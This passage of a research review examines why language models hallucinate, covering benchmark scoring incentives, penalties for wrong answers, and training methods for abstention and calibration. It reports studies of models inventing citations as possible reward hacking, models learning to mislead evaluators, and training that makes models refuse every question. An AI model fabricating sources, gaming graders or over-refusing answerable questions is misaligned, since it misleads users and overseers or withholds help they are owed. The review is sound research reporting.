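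Some of the ten have since lost influence. The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025. Artificial Analysis removed MMLU-Pro from its main index in January 2026 and GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, in September. In October it replaced Humanity's Last Exam with a cleaned-up version. But of the nine evaluations in the index in November 2026, only AA-Omniscience has a published scoring rule that gives credit for admitting ignorance.

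### Whether developers follow the scores

Kalai and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, write that developers in effect optimize benchmark scores throughout development, when they choose data, designs and training methods. They are well placed to know, but they offer no records of such decisions. They do document that companies publicize their scores. Google's summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results on GPQA, MMLU, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI has published results on the same tests. VentureBeat describes Artificial Analysis's rankings as closely watched by developers and business customers. It adds that AI companies' marketing had long cited the three benchmarks dropped in January 2026.

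This shows that companies want high scores, but not that they reject a more cautious model because it scores lower. OpenAI has released a more cautious model despite a lower score at least once: gpt-5-thinking-mini was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini. The strict version of the argument, that developers always release the more accurate model, is therefore false. A milder version is that developers are less likely to adopt a method if it lowers accuracy.

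OpenAI's stated policy also conflicts with binary grading. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues point out that it does not quantify how much worse a wrong answer is, which a benchmark must do to score answers.

### Putting a price on wrong answers

The classic remedy, which C. K. Chow analysed in 1970, is to subtract points for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

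p − (1 − p) × L

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points, the expected score for answering is above zero only if p, the chance of being right, is greater than t = L/(1 + L). Kalai and colleagues call t the correctness threshold. The table applies the formula to an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Average score for answering | Better choice |
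|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | 0.6 − 3.6 = −3.0 | Abstain |

A test can create the same incentive by giving partial credit for abstaining instead of penalizing wrong answers. With a confidence threshold of 75%, a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3, the same scores as on a test that deducts 3 points for a wrong answer.

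Examiners have long penalized wrong answers, but benchmarks that do so have usually applied the penalty during scoring without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, an approach they call an open rubric. For a penalty of 1, the prompt could specify that correct answers receive 1 and incorrect answers −1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. If the benchmark measures ordinary accuracy, the prompt would instruct the model to give its best guess, as in the SimpleQA rerun with GPT-5-mini. A cautious model then no longer loses accuracy by abstaining, because it can guess when instructed to.

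Claude Opus 4.5 shows how large that loss can be. Without instructions about guessing, it answered 37% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, 12 percentage points less than GPT-5. When asked to make their best guess, Opus 4.5 got 46% right and GPT-5 got 50%. Two thirds of the original gap therefore came from Opus 4.5 being less willing to guess.

### The consistency-check experiment

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether a known way of reducing hallucination would look like an improvement under each kind of grading. They used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The method was a simple consistency check:

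1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model reads both answers and judges whether they agree.
3. If they agree, the user gets the first answer. If they disagree, the model abstains.

The check resembles semantic entropy but uses two samples instead of ten. Each cell in the table gives the score without the check, then the score with it. A score of 1 would mean every answer was correct.

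| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers all four models' scores on ordinary accuracy but raises them when each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. The prompt expressed this penalty as an equivalent reward of half credit for abstaining.

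The gain came because wrong answers fell far more than correct ones. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44 to 14 per 100 questions while its correct answers fell by 7, but a developer who ranks methods by accuracy sees only the drop in correct answers. The wrong-answer counts here are calculated by subtracting the score from the number of correct answers, since the score with an unstated penalty of 1 is correct answers minus wrong ones.

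The middle column shows that the penalty matters more here than telling the model about it. GPT-5's score rose by 0.23 with a hidden penalty and by 0.12 with a stated one, because the model had already become more cautious when it read the rule. By the same figures, the check would raise GPT-5's score once the hidden penalty for a wrong answer exceeded about a quarter of a point, and would raise all four models' scores once it reached a little over half a point.

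Stating the scoring rule matters more when there is no penalty. If the prompt says that only correct answers count, a method that abstains makes no sense, so Kalai and colleagues had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. Accuracy then rose by 0.01 or 0.02 for every model. They conclude that the mitigation helps at every penalty, including zero, but they use the same name for a different procedure when the penalty is zero.

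There is also some doubt about which OpenAI model was tested. The published paper lists GPT-5, but the instructions for rerunning the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper Evaluating large language models for accuracy*, list GPT-5.2. Both give the same total cost of $2,778.56. The other three models show the same direction of result, so it does not depend on which OpenAI model was used.

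The experiment is evidence about which methods look worth adopting. A team that halves its model's errors has to explain a lower headline score when grading measures accuracy, but can report a higher one when grading penalizes errors. No developer in the experiment had to decide whether to adopt a method, and other considerations would affect that decision. The check needs two answers and a comparison for every question, so a company might reject it on cost under any grading rule.

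The experiment does not show what would happen if developers trained models under the new grading, because it involved no retraining. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models abstained more often but still guessed too much. Without the check, each scored below zero, so it would have done better by abstaining from every question. The prompt had removed the reward for unlikely guesses, but the models kept making them. This habit may come from earlier training that rewarded guesses, or the models may be poor at estimating how likely they are to be right. Retraining under a different scoring rule could correct the habit, but it would help less with poor estimates.

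Another difficulty with open rubrics is that a model could learn to abstain only when a prompt states a penalty, and users rarely state one. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary prompts are closer to real use. Scores under open rubrics would show whether a model can control its guessing, but evaluators would still need a separate test of how it behaves when the prompt states no penalty.

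### Invented citations as a test of incentive

If incentives sustain hallucination, models should make things up for reasons beyond a lack of knowledge. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tried to separate the effect of incentives from that of missing knowledge by following open models through successive stages of training. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is supposed to measure, in this case by producing answers that look well sourced but are not. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and the analysis before querying any model.

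The study has 900 questions on American federal court cases, scientific papers and medicine. A third are about well-known works, a third about obscure ones, such as papers with 2 to 49 citations, and a third about subjects on which no work exists. Naboulsi gave them to twelve models from three families (two sizes of Tülu 3 and one of OLMo 2). Each family includes the pretrained model and versions saved after three stages of post-training. Each model answered every question under four different prompts, producing 43,200 responses with 40,840 citations. Software looked up each citation in legal and scholarly databases, and a language model with web search rechecked those the software could not confirm.

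The key comparison is between obscure works and subjects with no literature at all. A model is unlikely to have memorized the obscure works, so it has almost as little information about them as about the nonexistent literature. Naboulsi reasoned that if ignorance alone caused fabrication, models should behave similarly on both. If reward caused it, fabrication about obscure works should grow the most over the stages of training, because a real answer exists and the incentive to invent one is strongest.

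Fabrication rose sharply, but not detectably faster for obscure works than for well-known ones. On obscure works, the estimated share of responses with at least one fake citation rose from 4.8% for pretrained models to 56.7% after the last stage. The odds of a fake citation grew 1.09 times as fast per stage for obscure works as for well-known ones (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21). With twelve models, the study had only a 73% chance of finding an effect of the expected size, so Naboulsi added three more, which raised the chance to 83%. The ratio then fell to 0.93 (0.86 to 1.01), slightly in the opposite direction.

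The failed prediction is weaker evidence about incentives than it may seem. A grader who does not check citations cannot tell an obscure work from a famous one, so a reward for citing sources would apply to every question and raise fabrication everywhere, as happened here. The result is evidence against the idea that models fabricate selectively where fakes are hardest to expose, but it does not show whether a general reward for citing or something else caused the overall rise.

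The timing fits less well with an explanation based on grading. After training on example conversations, which teaches by imitation and doesn't score the model's own answers, the odds of a fake citation were already 10 times as high as in the pretrained models. They were 17 times as high after training on preferences, and the last stage added nothing. Grading could still have played a part if people had chosen the example conversations because they looked well sourced, but most of the increase came before training rewarded any of the model's own answers.

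### Asking for sources

Naboulsi's clearest result comes from changing only the prompt. Requesting at least two academic citations raised the share of post-trained models' responses containing a fake citation from 34% to 74%. With a request for an equally long answer that didn't mention sources, the share was about 45%, so length explains only part of the increase. Across all twelve models, telling them that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation reduced the share of responses that cited anything to 32%, compared with 68% without any instruction.

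The fabrication rate of the three original pretrained models fell from 9% to 0.8% when they were asked for citations, but this is not a sign of honesty, because they mostly stopped citing. A fourth pretrained model, Qwen2.5-72B, cited readily, and its fabrication rate rose from 48% to 72%.

Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but not proven. Post-training teaches models to do what users ask, and a model that cannot look up sources will invent some if it obeys a request for them. The study does not show whether models invent sources because of this obedience or because they learned to seek reward. Testing that would require comparing two copies of a model trained with different rewards.

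A classifier trained on the internal activity of the smaller Tülu 3 model separated its fake citations from its real ones with an AUROC of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance, at 0.43. Naboulsi warns against concluding that the model knows which citations are fake, but the first classifier's result does suggest that there was some information that training could have used to discourage them.

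The exact percentages are not very reliable. In a sample that Naboulsi labelled by hand, the checking procedure caught 78% of the fake citations, but 22% of the citations it called fake were not fake. No one else labelled any of the sample. The language model used as a judge also became more likely to call citations fake partway through the work, although this change did not differ detectably between stages of training. The increase from 34% to 74% is too large for these errors to explain, but the study covers only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so it provides no evidence about the leading commercial ones.

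### Laboratories facing the same leaderboards

If leaderboards reward guessing, every developer has the same reason to build models that guess, yet their models differ greatly in how often they do. In the consistency-check experiment, before the check was applied and with no instruction about guessing, Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about 33% of the SimpleQA questions, GPT-5 on about 7%, Grok 4 on 4% and Gemini 3 Pro on 1%. These figures are calculated from the scores by subtraction and could be off by about a percentage point. At the launch of AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues also found that Anthropic's models had the three lowest conditional hallucination rates.

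The differences show that leaderboards do not determine how often a model abstains. The incentive to guess may still exist, since a company can accept a lower score in return for something it values more. Anthropic apparently did so with Opus 4.5, which lost about nine points of accuracy on SimpleQA by not guessing. If the argument is right, abstaining should lower scores in this way. But Anthropic's models were already abstaining far more often than OpenAI's in 2024, and the company remained a leading developer, so a company could evidently resist the pressure.

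Leaderboards alone also don't easily explain changes within one company. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 guessed much less than GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 guessed more again, within a few months and under largely the same public tests. Something internal must have changed, such as the training data, the rewards or the priorities of the people in charge.

### What raters and customers reward

Like benchmarks, post-training can reward confident guessing. A rater who compares a response that gives a date with one that admits ignorance, and does not look up the date, may well prefer the first. The incentive to guess is then stronger than under binary grading, because even a wrong answer can earn credit.

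The effect can be calculated. Suppose a rater mistakes a share f of wrong answers for correct ones and subtracts L points for each error that they do catch. The average score for answering is then

p + (1 − p) × f − (1 − p) × (1 − f) × L

If the rater misses half of the errors and the penalty is 1, the last two terms cancel, and the model again earns p for answering and 0 for abstaining, as if there were no penalty. Changing the scoring rule therefore achieves little unless raters can recognize errors. They mostly can on short factual questions with reference answers, but checking long answers full of citations takes much longer.

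Naboulsi illustrates what a careless grader would reward with a simple program that scored responses only on surface features of their citations, such as number and format, and not on whether the cited works existed. In pairs of responses from the OLMo 2 family, the program favoured the post-trained model over the pretrained one 86% of the time. When Naboulsi compared only pairs with equal numbers of citations, the figure fell to 52% and nearly all of those pairs were ties, which indicates that the program was rewarding quantity. No human raters took part, so the example illustrates how a bad measure could favour fabrication but does not show that real raters behave this way. Naboulsi also cites a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, who found that models trained on human feedback learned to mislead evaluators although nobody had trained them to.

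AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of business reports and similar work that makes up 15% of Artificial Analysis's main index, has a limited version of this weakness. The model that checks submissions against the marking criteria is not given the source files. Because it cannot confirm what they contain, it is instructed to judge citations on whether they are "present, specific, and well-formed". Criteria that specify the right figures would still catch many falsehoods, but a well-formatted reference to the wrong page could pass.

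Commercial pressure may work in the same direction. Customers notice immediately when an assistant declines to answer, but they may never discover that an answer was wrong. A company whose model abstains on half of all difficult questions could lose users to one whose model always answers. The balance may differ in law and medicine, since an invented case can get a lawyer fined. The strength of these preferences is an empirical question that the argument about benchmarks does not settle. If they are strong, developers would have reason to let models keep guessing in some cases even after every leaderboard had changed its scoring rules.

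These other incentives are consistent with the mathematics of binary grading, but they make it difficult to measure how much such grading contributes to hallucination. Benchmark scores, raters' choices and customers' habits may all favour an answer over an abstention. To separate their effects, a developer would have to change one and keep the others fixed.

### Why earlier hallucination tests did not remove the incentive

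Researchers had tests for false answers before Kalai and colleagues made their argument. TruthfulQA accepted abstentions in 2022, and SimpleQA counted them separately in 2024. If grading were the reason hallucination persisted, one might expect these tests to have solved it.

Kalai and colleagues reply that a few such tests cannot outweigh many that reward guessing. A small calculation supports them. Suppose a developer averages scores from ten tests of 100 questions each, and on each test the model is unsure about 20 questions but would guess 6 of them correctly. Guessing adds 6 points on an ordinary test and loses 14 − 6 = 8 points on a test that deducts 1 point per wrong answer. If only one of the ten tests has the penalty, guessing still raises the average by (9 × 6 − 8) / 10 = 4.6 points. At least five of the tests would need the penalty for abstaining to score higher.

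The calculation also suggests an easier remedy than changing every major benchmark. If one test deducted 9 points for each wrong answer, guessing would lower the score on it by 14 × 9 − 6 = 120 points, more than the 54 points gained on the other nine tests. A few severe tests could in principle offset many lenient ones, as long as developers and customers did not ignore them. That condition may be hard to meet, because companies choose which results to publicize.

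Even SimpleQA, a hallucination benchmark, rewards guessing when accuracy is its headline figure. Kalai and colleagues note that it is often reported this way, against its creators' intentions, and cite Google's launch of Gemini 3 as an example.

The reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument difficult to refute, because any hallucination test that fails to change models can be said to have had too little weight. The argument yields a firm prediction only for cases where such a test carries weight in a prominent ranking.

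### AA-Omniscience in the main index

Artificial Analysis created something close to that situation in January 2026, when it added AA-Omniscience to its Intelligence Index, the average by which it ranks models. In June 2026 it began counting two parts of the test separately, with a weight of 8% for accuracy and 4% for the non-hallucination rate (1 minus the conditional hallucination rate). It raised these weights to 10% and 5% in September and kept them when it moved to the new question set in October.

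Under these weights, guessing can lower a model's score even though accuracy counts twice as much, because extra errors sharply raise the conditional rate. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 25 wrong and abstains on 25. Its conditional rate is 50%, so it earns 5 points of the index for accuracy and 2.5 for not hallucinating. If it guesses on the remaining 25 and gets 10 right, its accuracy rises to 60%, but its conditional rate reaches 100% because it no longer abstains. Its total falls from 7.5 points to 6. If the whole 15% had depended on accuracy, the same guesses would have raised its score from 7.5 to 9.

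The effect on the overall ranking is limited, because the other evaluations make up 85% of the index. Harvey LAB-AA, a separate legal benchmark from Artificial Analysis, is stricter in that it gives no credit for work containing a material hallucination, which discourages unnecessary claims. But it also fails work that misses any of the marking criteria, so a model that omits a required fact it doesn't know scores no better than one that invents it.

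Some models did guess less after January 2026, notably Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the two Gemini 4 models at the top of Artificial Analysis's November hallucination ranking. But Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5.1 were already more cautious before the index changed, and GPT-5.5, released three months afterward, guessed at least as readily as GPT-5.

The dates alone cannot show that the AA-Omniscience index caused Google's improvement. The index had been public since November 2025, and OpenAI had published its argument about grading before that, so developers had several reasons to reconsider how often their models guess. Google could also have been responding to customers, or have found a better training method. If the index had an effect, it should appear as a shift across several companies, and on questions unlike those in AA-Omniscience, because a model trained to suit one test might abstain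 on that test and keep guessing elsewhere.

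## Training models to abstain and what it costs

In the consistency-check experiment, Kalai and colleagues changed how a test grades answers but did not retrain any model. Other researchers have retrained small open models, penalizing wrong answers more than abstentions. On short questions, this often removed more than half of the wrong answers, but it also removed correct ones. The models lost between about one correct answer per hundred questions and all their correct answers, depending on the size of the penalty and how well the model could identify its wrong answers.

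### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

R-Tuning, a method that Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, trains a model to decline the questions it fails. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, built a version of it to compare with their own method:

1. Ask the model each training question 256 times.
2. If no response is correct, replace the question's reference answer with "I don't know".
3. Fine-tune the model to reproduce the reference answers, including the replacements.

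On four sets of factual questions answered from memory, this training cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's wrong answers from 61.4% to 11.3%. Correct answers also fell by more than half, from 22.7% to 9.8%. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the original reference answers, its wrong answers rose to 78.7%. They suggest that training a model to state facts it doesn't know encourages it to make up others.

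Training a model to abstain can also make it decline questions in other subjects that it could otherwise answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a model trained with R-Tuning abstained 91.3% of the time and got 2.4% right, compared with 83.0% right without that training. The training questions had all been factual, so the model had apparently learned to decline questions in general.

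Preference training suits long answers better. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Katherine Tian and colleagues sampled several responses to each prompt, estimated how many of the claims in each were true, and trained the model to prefer the more accurate response in each pair. A model trained this way can improve by leaving out a doubtful claim without declining the whole request, but it may also learn to say less.

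### How a three-way reward works

Fine-tuning trains a model to copy fixed answers, whereas reinforcement learning scores the answers it currently writes. The usual outcome reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an abstention. A three-way reward does the same but gives −L for a wrong answer.

In the earlier example, a model gave eight responses to a hard problem, of which two were right, four were wrong and two were abstentions. The outcome reward made further attempts more likely. With a penalty of L = 1 for each wrong answer, the rewards add up to 2 − 4 = −2, an average of −0.25. Subtracting that average gives +1.25 for each right answer, −0.75 for each wrong one and +0.25 for each abstention. The six attempts now total −0.5 and the two abstentions +0.5, so training makes the model more likely to abstain on this problem. Training still reinforces the right answers most strongly,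 so the model can also learn to solve the problem.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) derives the same threshold for training, L/(1 + L), as Chow's rule gives for exams. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on each of 40 questions, 70% on each of another 30 and 20% on each of the last 30, and that its confidence estimates match these chances exactly.

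| Penalty L | Answers only above | Correct | Wrong | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 65 | 35 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 59 | 11 | 30 |
| 9 | 90% | 38 | 2 | 60 |
| 20 | 95.2% | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 avoids 24 wrong answers but loses 6 correct ones. Raising it from 1 to 9 avoids only 9 more wrong answers and loses another 21 correct ones. At 20, the model abstains from every question, because even an answer with a 95% chance of being correct has a negative expected score (0.95 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.05).

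Whether the model with a penalty of 9 refuses too much depends on the user. For someone who loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one, it scores 38 − 2 = 36 points, while the model with a penalty of 1 scores 59 − 11 = 48. A model that perfectly judges its chances of being right can therefore still refuse too much, because the developer set a higher penalty for wrong answers than the user would.

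### Changing only the reward

TruthRL uses a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer. Wei and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained models on questions from one benchmark, CRAG, and tested them on CRAG and three others. For comparison, they also trained a version with a two-way reward, which scores an abstention as badly as a wrong answer. Both versions had the same starting model, training questions and algorithm, so any difference between them comes from the reward. The table gives averages over the four benchmarks for Llama 3.1 8B, answering from memory. The remaining responses are abstentions.

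| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The two-way reward eliminated abstention. Compared with it, the three-way reward reduced wrong answers by two thirds, or 43 per 100 questions, and correct answers by 5.7 per 100. Abstaining on the same number of questions at random would have avoided about 31 wrong answers and lost about 18 correct ones. The model therefore had a usable signal of which answers were likely to be wrong, and changing the reward was enough to make it abstain based on that signal.

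The model trained with R-Tuning abstained nearly as often but was much worse at abstaining on the questions it would otherwise get wrong, giving 11 fewer correct answers and 13 more wrong ones per 100 questions. One likely reason is that R-Tuning's labels describe what the model could answer before training. Wei and colleagues added such labels to the three-way reward, with a bonus for abstaining on questions the model had failed earlier. With retrieved documents in the prompt, the share of wrong answers stayed at about 19% and the share of correct ones fell slightly. They attribute this failure to the labels going out of date as the model learns.

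The three-way model did worse than its average on MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions require several linked facts. It answered 8.2% of the questions correctly and 16.0% incorrectly, so about two thirds of its answers were wrong. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. Since the reward did not make these guesses worthwhile, the model either misjudged its chances or had not learned to apply the rule to questions of this type.

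### Penalties that produce too many refusals

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping the rewards for correct and wrong answers at 1 and −1. The next table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, this time with retrieved documents. The thresholds and the shares of correct answers are calculated from the published figures.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Abstentions |
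|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Moving from −0.5 to 0 avoided 7.5 wrong answers per 100 questions and lost about one correct answer. Moving from 0 to 0.5 avoided 3.6 more wrong answers and lost six more correct ones. As in the invented example, the model gives up its worst guesses first, so further abstention loses more correct answers for each wrong answer avoided.

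*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found a steeper version of this trade-off in mathematics. The study trained separate copies of a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on competition problems, each with a different penalty for wrong answers. A penalty of 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25%, while correct answers fell by about one point, to 87.6%. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems and got only about 63% right, roughly 25 points fewer than with a penalty of 1.

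Their experiments used logic puzzles in which each character is either a truth-teller or a liar, and the solver has to work out which. With penalties of 1 to 5 for a wrong answer, a smaller Qwen model answered fewer than 2% of the puzzles incorrectly, compared with about 15% when errors carried no penalty. It abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. With a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% early in training, then fell back to 10% as the model learned which ones it could solve. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

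A model can also collapse when the penalty is moderate. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" at the start of training, when most of the informative groups of responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In these groups, abstaining earns the higher reward. The model may then stop attempting the questions before it produces a correct answer that training could reinforce.

The effect of a given reward also depends on the model. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a reward of 0.3 for abstaining made IBM's 2-billion-parameter Granite model decline every question from a medical exam. With the same reward, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model declined 41% of the questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. On open-ended questions, the training failed because the models wrote "I don't know" so rarely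 at the start that the algorithm had almost no abstentions to reward.

One remedy is to adjust the reward during training, as *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) does for models that search the web. The reward for abstaining on a question starts at 1 minus the model's estimated chance of answering it correctly, so it is higher for questions that the model usually fails. The program then lowers the reward if the model abstains more often than those estimates justify and raises it if the model abstains too rarely.

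### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can avoid choosing a penalty in advance by training a model to report how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this with a method called RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earns

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A correct answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer with 90% confidence loses 0.81, while a wrong answer with 10% confidence loses only 0.01.

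If the answer has probability p of being correct, the model maximizes its average reward by reporting q = p, which gives an average reward of p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. Without the first c in the formula, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and reporting zero confidence in it.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions with short passages, some of which lacked the necessary evidence. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. With ordinary outcome rewards, the model answered 63.0% of questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same error it would have had by claiming 100% confidence every time. With RLCR, it answered 62.1% correctly and had an error of 0.03.

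Models trained with RLCR give about as many wrong answers as ordinarily trained models, but their stated confidence is more accurate. A false answer with a stated confidence of 20% is hardly presented as fact, so in that sense the model hallucinates less. The benefit disappears if the software hides the number or the user ignores it. Someone still has to choose the confidence level below which the model abstains.

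The calibration carried over only partly to other subjects. On six other sets of questions, the calibration error was 0.21, seven times as high as on the training task but lower than with ordinary training (0.46) or the untrained model (0.40). The model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another. In a variant for mathematics, Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty. This improved calibration on other subjects but lowered accuracy there from 50.9% to 43.8%.

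Reasoning about confidence also makes responses longer. The RLCR model averaged 249 tokens per question, compared with 92 after ordinary training. When the researchers told it to skip the analysis and give only an answer and a confidence score, it used 113 tokens and its calibration error rose to 0.09. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward, and developers can get it with little extra computation.

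*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used similar rewards to train a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone. On SimpleQA, the model's calibration error was comparable to those of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its accuracy was far lower. This is some evidence that calibration learned on mathematics transfers to factual questions, but low accuracy makes good calibration easier to achieve. A model that is right 5% of the time can be well calibrated by reporting 5% confidence in every answer, which would not help anyone decide which answers to trust.

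Wu and colleagues also adapted the method to longer responses by having the model mark individual steps of a mathematical solution as doubtful instead of withholding the whole solution. They measured success by the logarithm of the improvement in the ratio of correct to wrong output. Marking single steps scored 0.183, compared with 0.806 for declining whole answers. The training reward depended only on whether the final answer was right, so the training does not carry over directly to a biography or a legal memo, which has no single final answer to check.

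### One model for several levels of caution

A doctor and a quiz player want different confidence thresholds, and training a separate model for each is expensive. Wu and colleagues first tried stating the required confidence in the prompt, drawing a new value at random for each training question and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. The model abstained about equally often whatever the prompt required, and too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues similarly found that a single model trained on several penalties responded only weakly to the penalty in the prompt. They argued that one model has too little capacity to serve every attitude to risk.

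He and colleagues traced the failure to the training algorithm instead. Many versions of it subtract the average reward of a group of responses and then divide by the standard deviation, which measures the spread of the rewards. Suppose a model gives four wrong answers and four abstentions, and abstentions earn 0. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the wrong answers score −1 and the abstentions +1. With a penalty of 9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the scores are the same, and the division has erased the difference between a mild penalty and a severe one. Only groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve that difference, and such groups were rare.

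Leaving out the division restores the difference, but the penalty then grows without limit as the required confidence approaches 100%. He and colleagues therefore shrink all the rewards for demanding targets by the same factor, which doesn't change whether answering or abstaining earns more reward. They phase this in, because using the full reduction from the start made the model ignore the targets again.

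With these changes, one model with 4 billion parameters did adjust to the accuracy requested in the prompt. As the requested accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, its abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%. When told to answer everything, it was about as accurate as a model with ordinary training. The capacity argument was therefore wrong, at least for this range of targets, though the model still fell short of the 90% target.

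The shortfall varied greatly by subject. He and colleagues measured overconfidence as the number of points by which accuracy on answered questions fell below the target, averaged over ten targets from 0% to 90%. The new training reduced the overconfidence of their larger model, which has 30 billion parameters, from 22.1 points to zero on a mathematics competition. On AA-Omniscience it fell from 26.5 to 20.9 points, and on SimpleQA Verified only from 37.2 to 36.8.

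On SimpleQA, the model was little better than chance at choosing which questions to decline. The nine accuracy targets above zero add up to 450 points and the shortfalls to 368, so the model averaged about 9% accuracy on the questions it chose to answer, compared with 8.3% when it had to answer every question. It did abstain more often than the model with ordinary training, since its overall score improved although its answers were hardly more accurate.

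He and colleagues explain that errors on SimpleQA more often come from missing facts, so the model has less basis for telling which questions it can answer. The training data may also be partly responsible, because it consisted of mathematics problems and HotpotQA, neither of which tests recall of obscure facts as SimpleQA does. TruthRL, which trained on factual questions, was much better at abstaining on the right questions, but it was tested on benchmarks where the model could answer far more of the questions.

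### Abstaining without retraining

Asking a model to be careful is easier than retraining it, but the results are inconsistent. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models that a wrong answer would lose them up to 100 points and that they could abstain. On mathematics, medical and science questions, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and were wrong more than 10% of the time. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, however, stated penalties made four leading models more cautious on SimpleQA. The difference may lie in the questions, since a model has more reason to doubt its answer about an obscure date than its answer to a problem it has just worked through step by step.

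A more elaborate approach, from Şenol's *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (September 2026), makes the model assess its knowledge before it answers. The first of three prompts has the model list the information the question requires, the second has it rate its confidence in each item, and the third requests an answer only if the average rating is at least 0.9. Across 11 models tested on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, wrong answers fell from 13.1% to 8.9%, while the models abstained on 12.3% of the questions.

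About 69% of those abstentions withheld an answer that the same model got right when it had to choose. Random abstention would have withheld a right answer 87% of the time, so the ratings helped only a little. Abstaining removed about eight correct answers and four wrong ones per 100 questions, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least twice as much harm as a right one does good. The tradeoff was far better on a smaller set of ordinary factual questions, where five models lost about three correct answers per 100 and avoided 14 wrong ones.

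On the ordinary questions, only 67% of the answers that passed the 0.9 cut-off were correct, so the cut-off doesn't guarantee 90% accuracy. Şenol therefore treats it as a setting to tune for each use. The reported accuracy of Mistral 7B, a small older model, is almost exactly the same as that of GPT-5.5. This is hard to believe, so the results need independent confirmation.

Checks like these multiply the computation for every question, including easy ones. Şenol's method and the consistency check each need three model calls instead of one, and semantic entropy needs ten answers. Trained abstention can use extra calls more selectively. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each mathematics problem to their most cautious model first and moved on to a less cautious one only if the first abstained. This reached 90.0% accuracy with an average of 1.58 calls, close to the result of a majority vote among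 16 answers.

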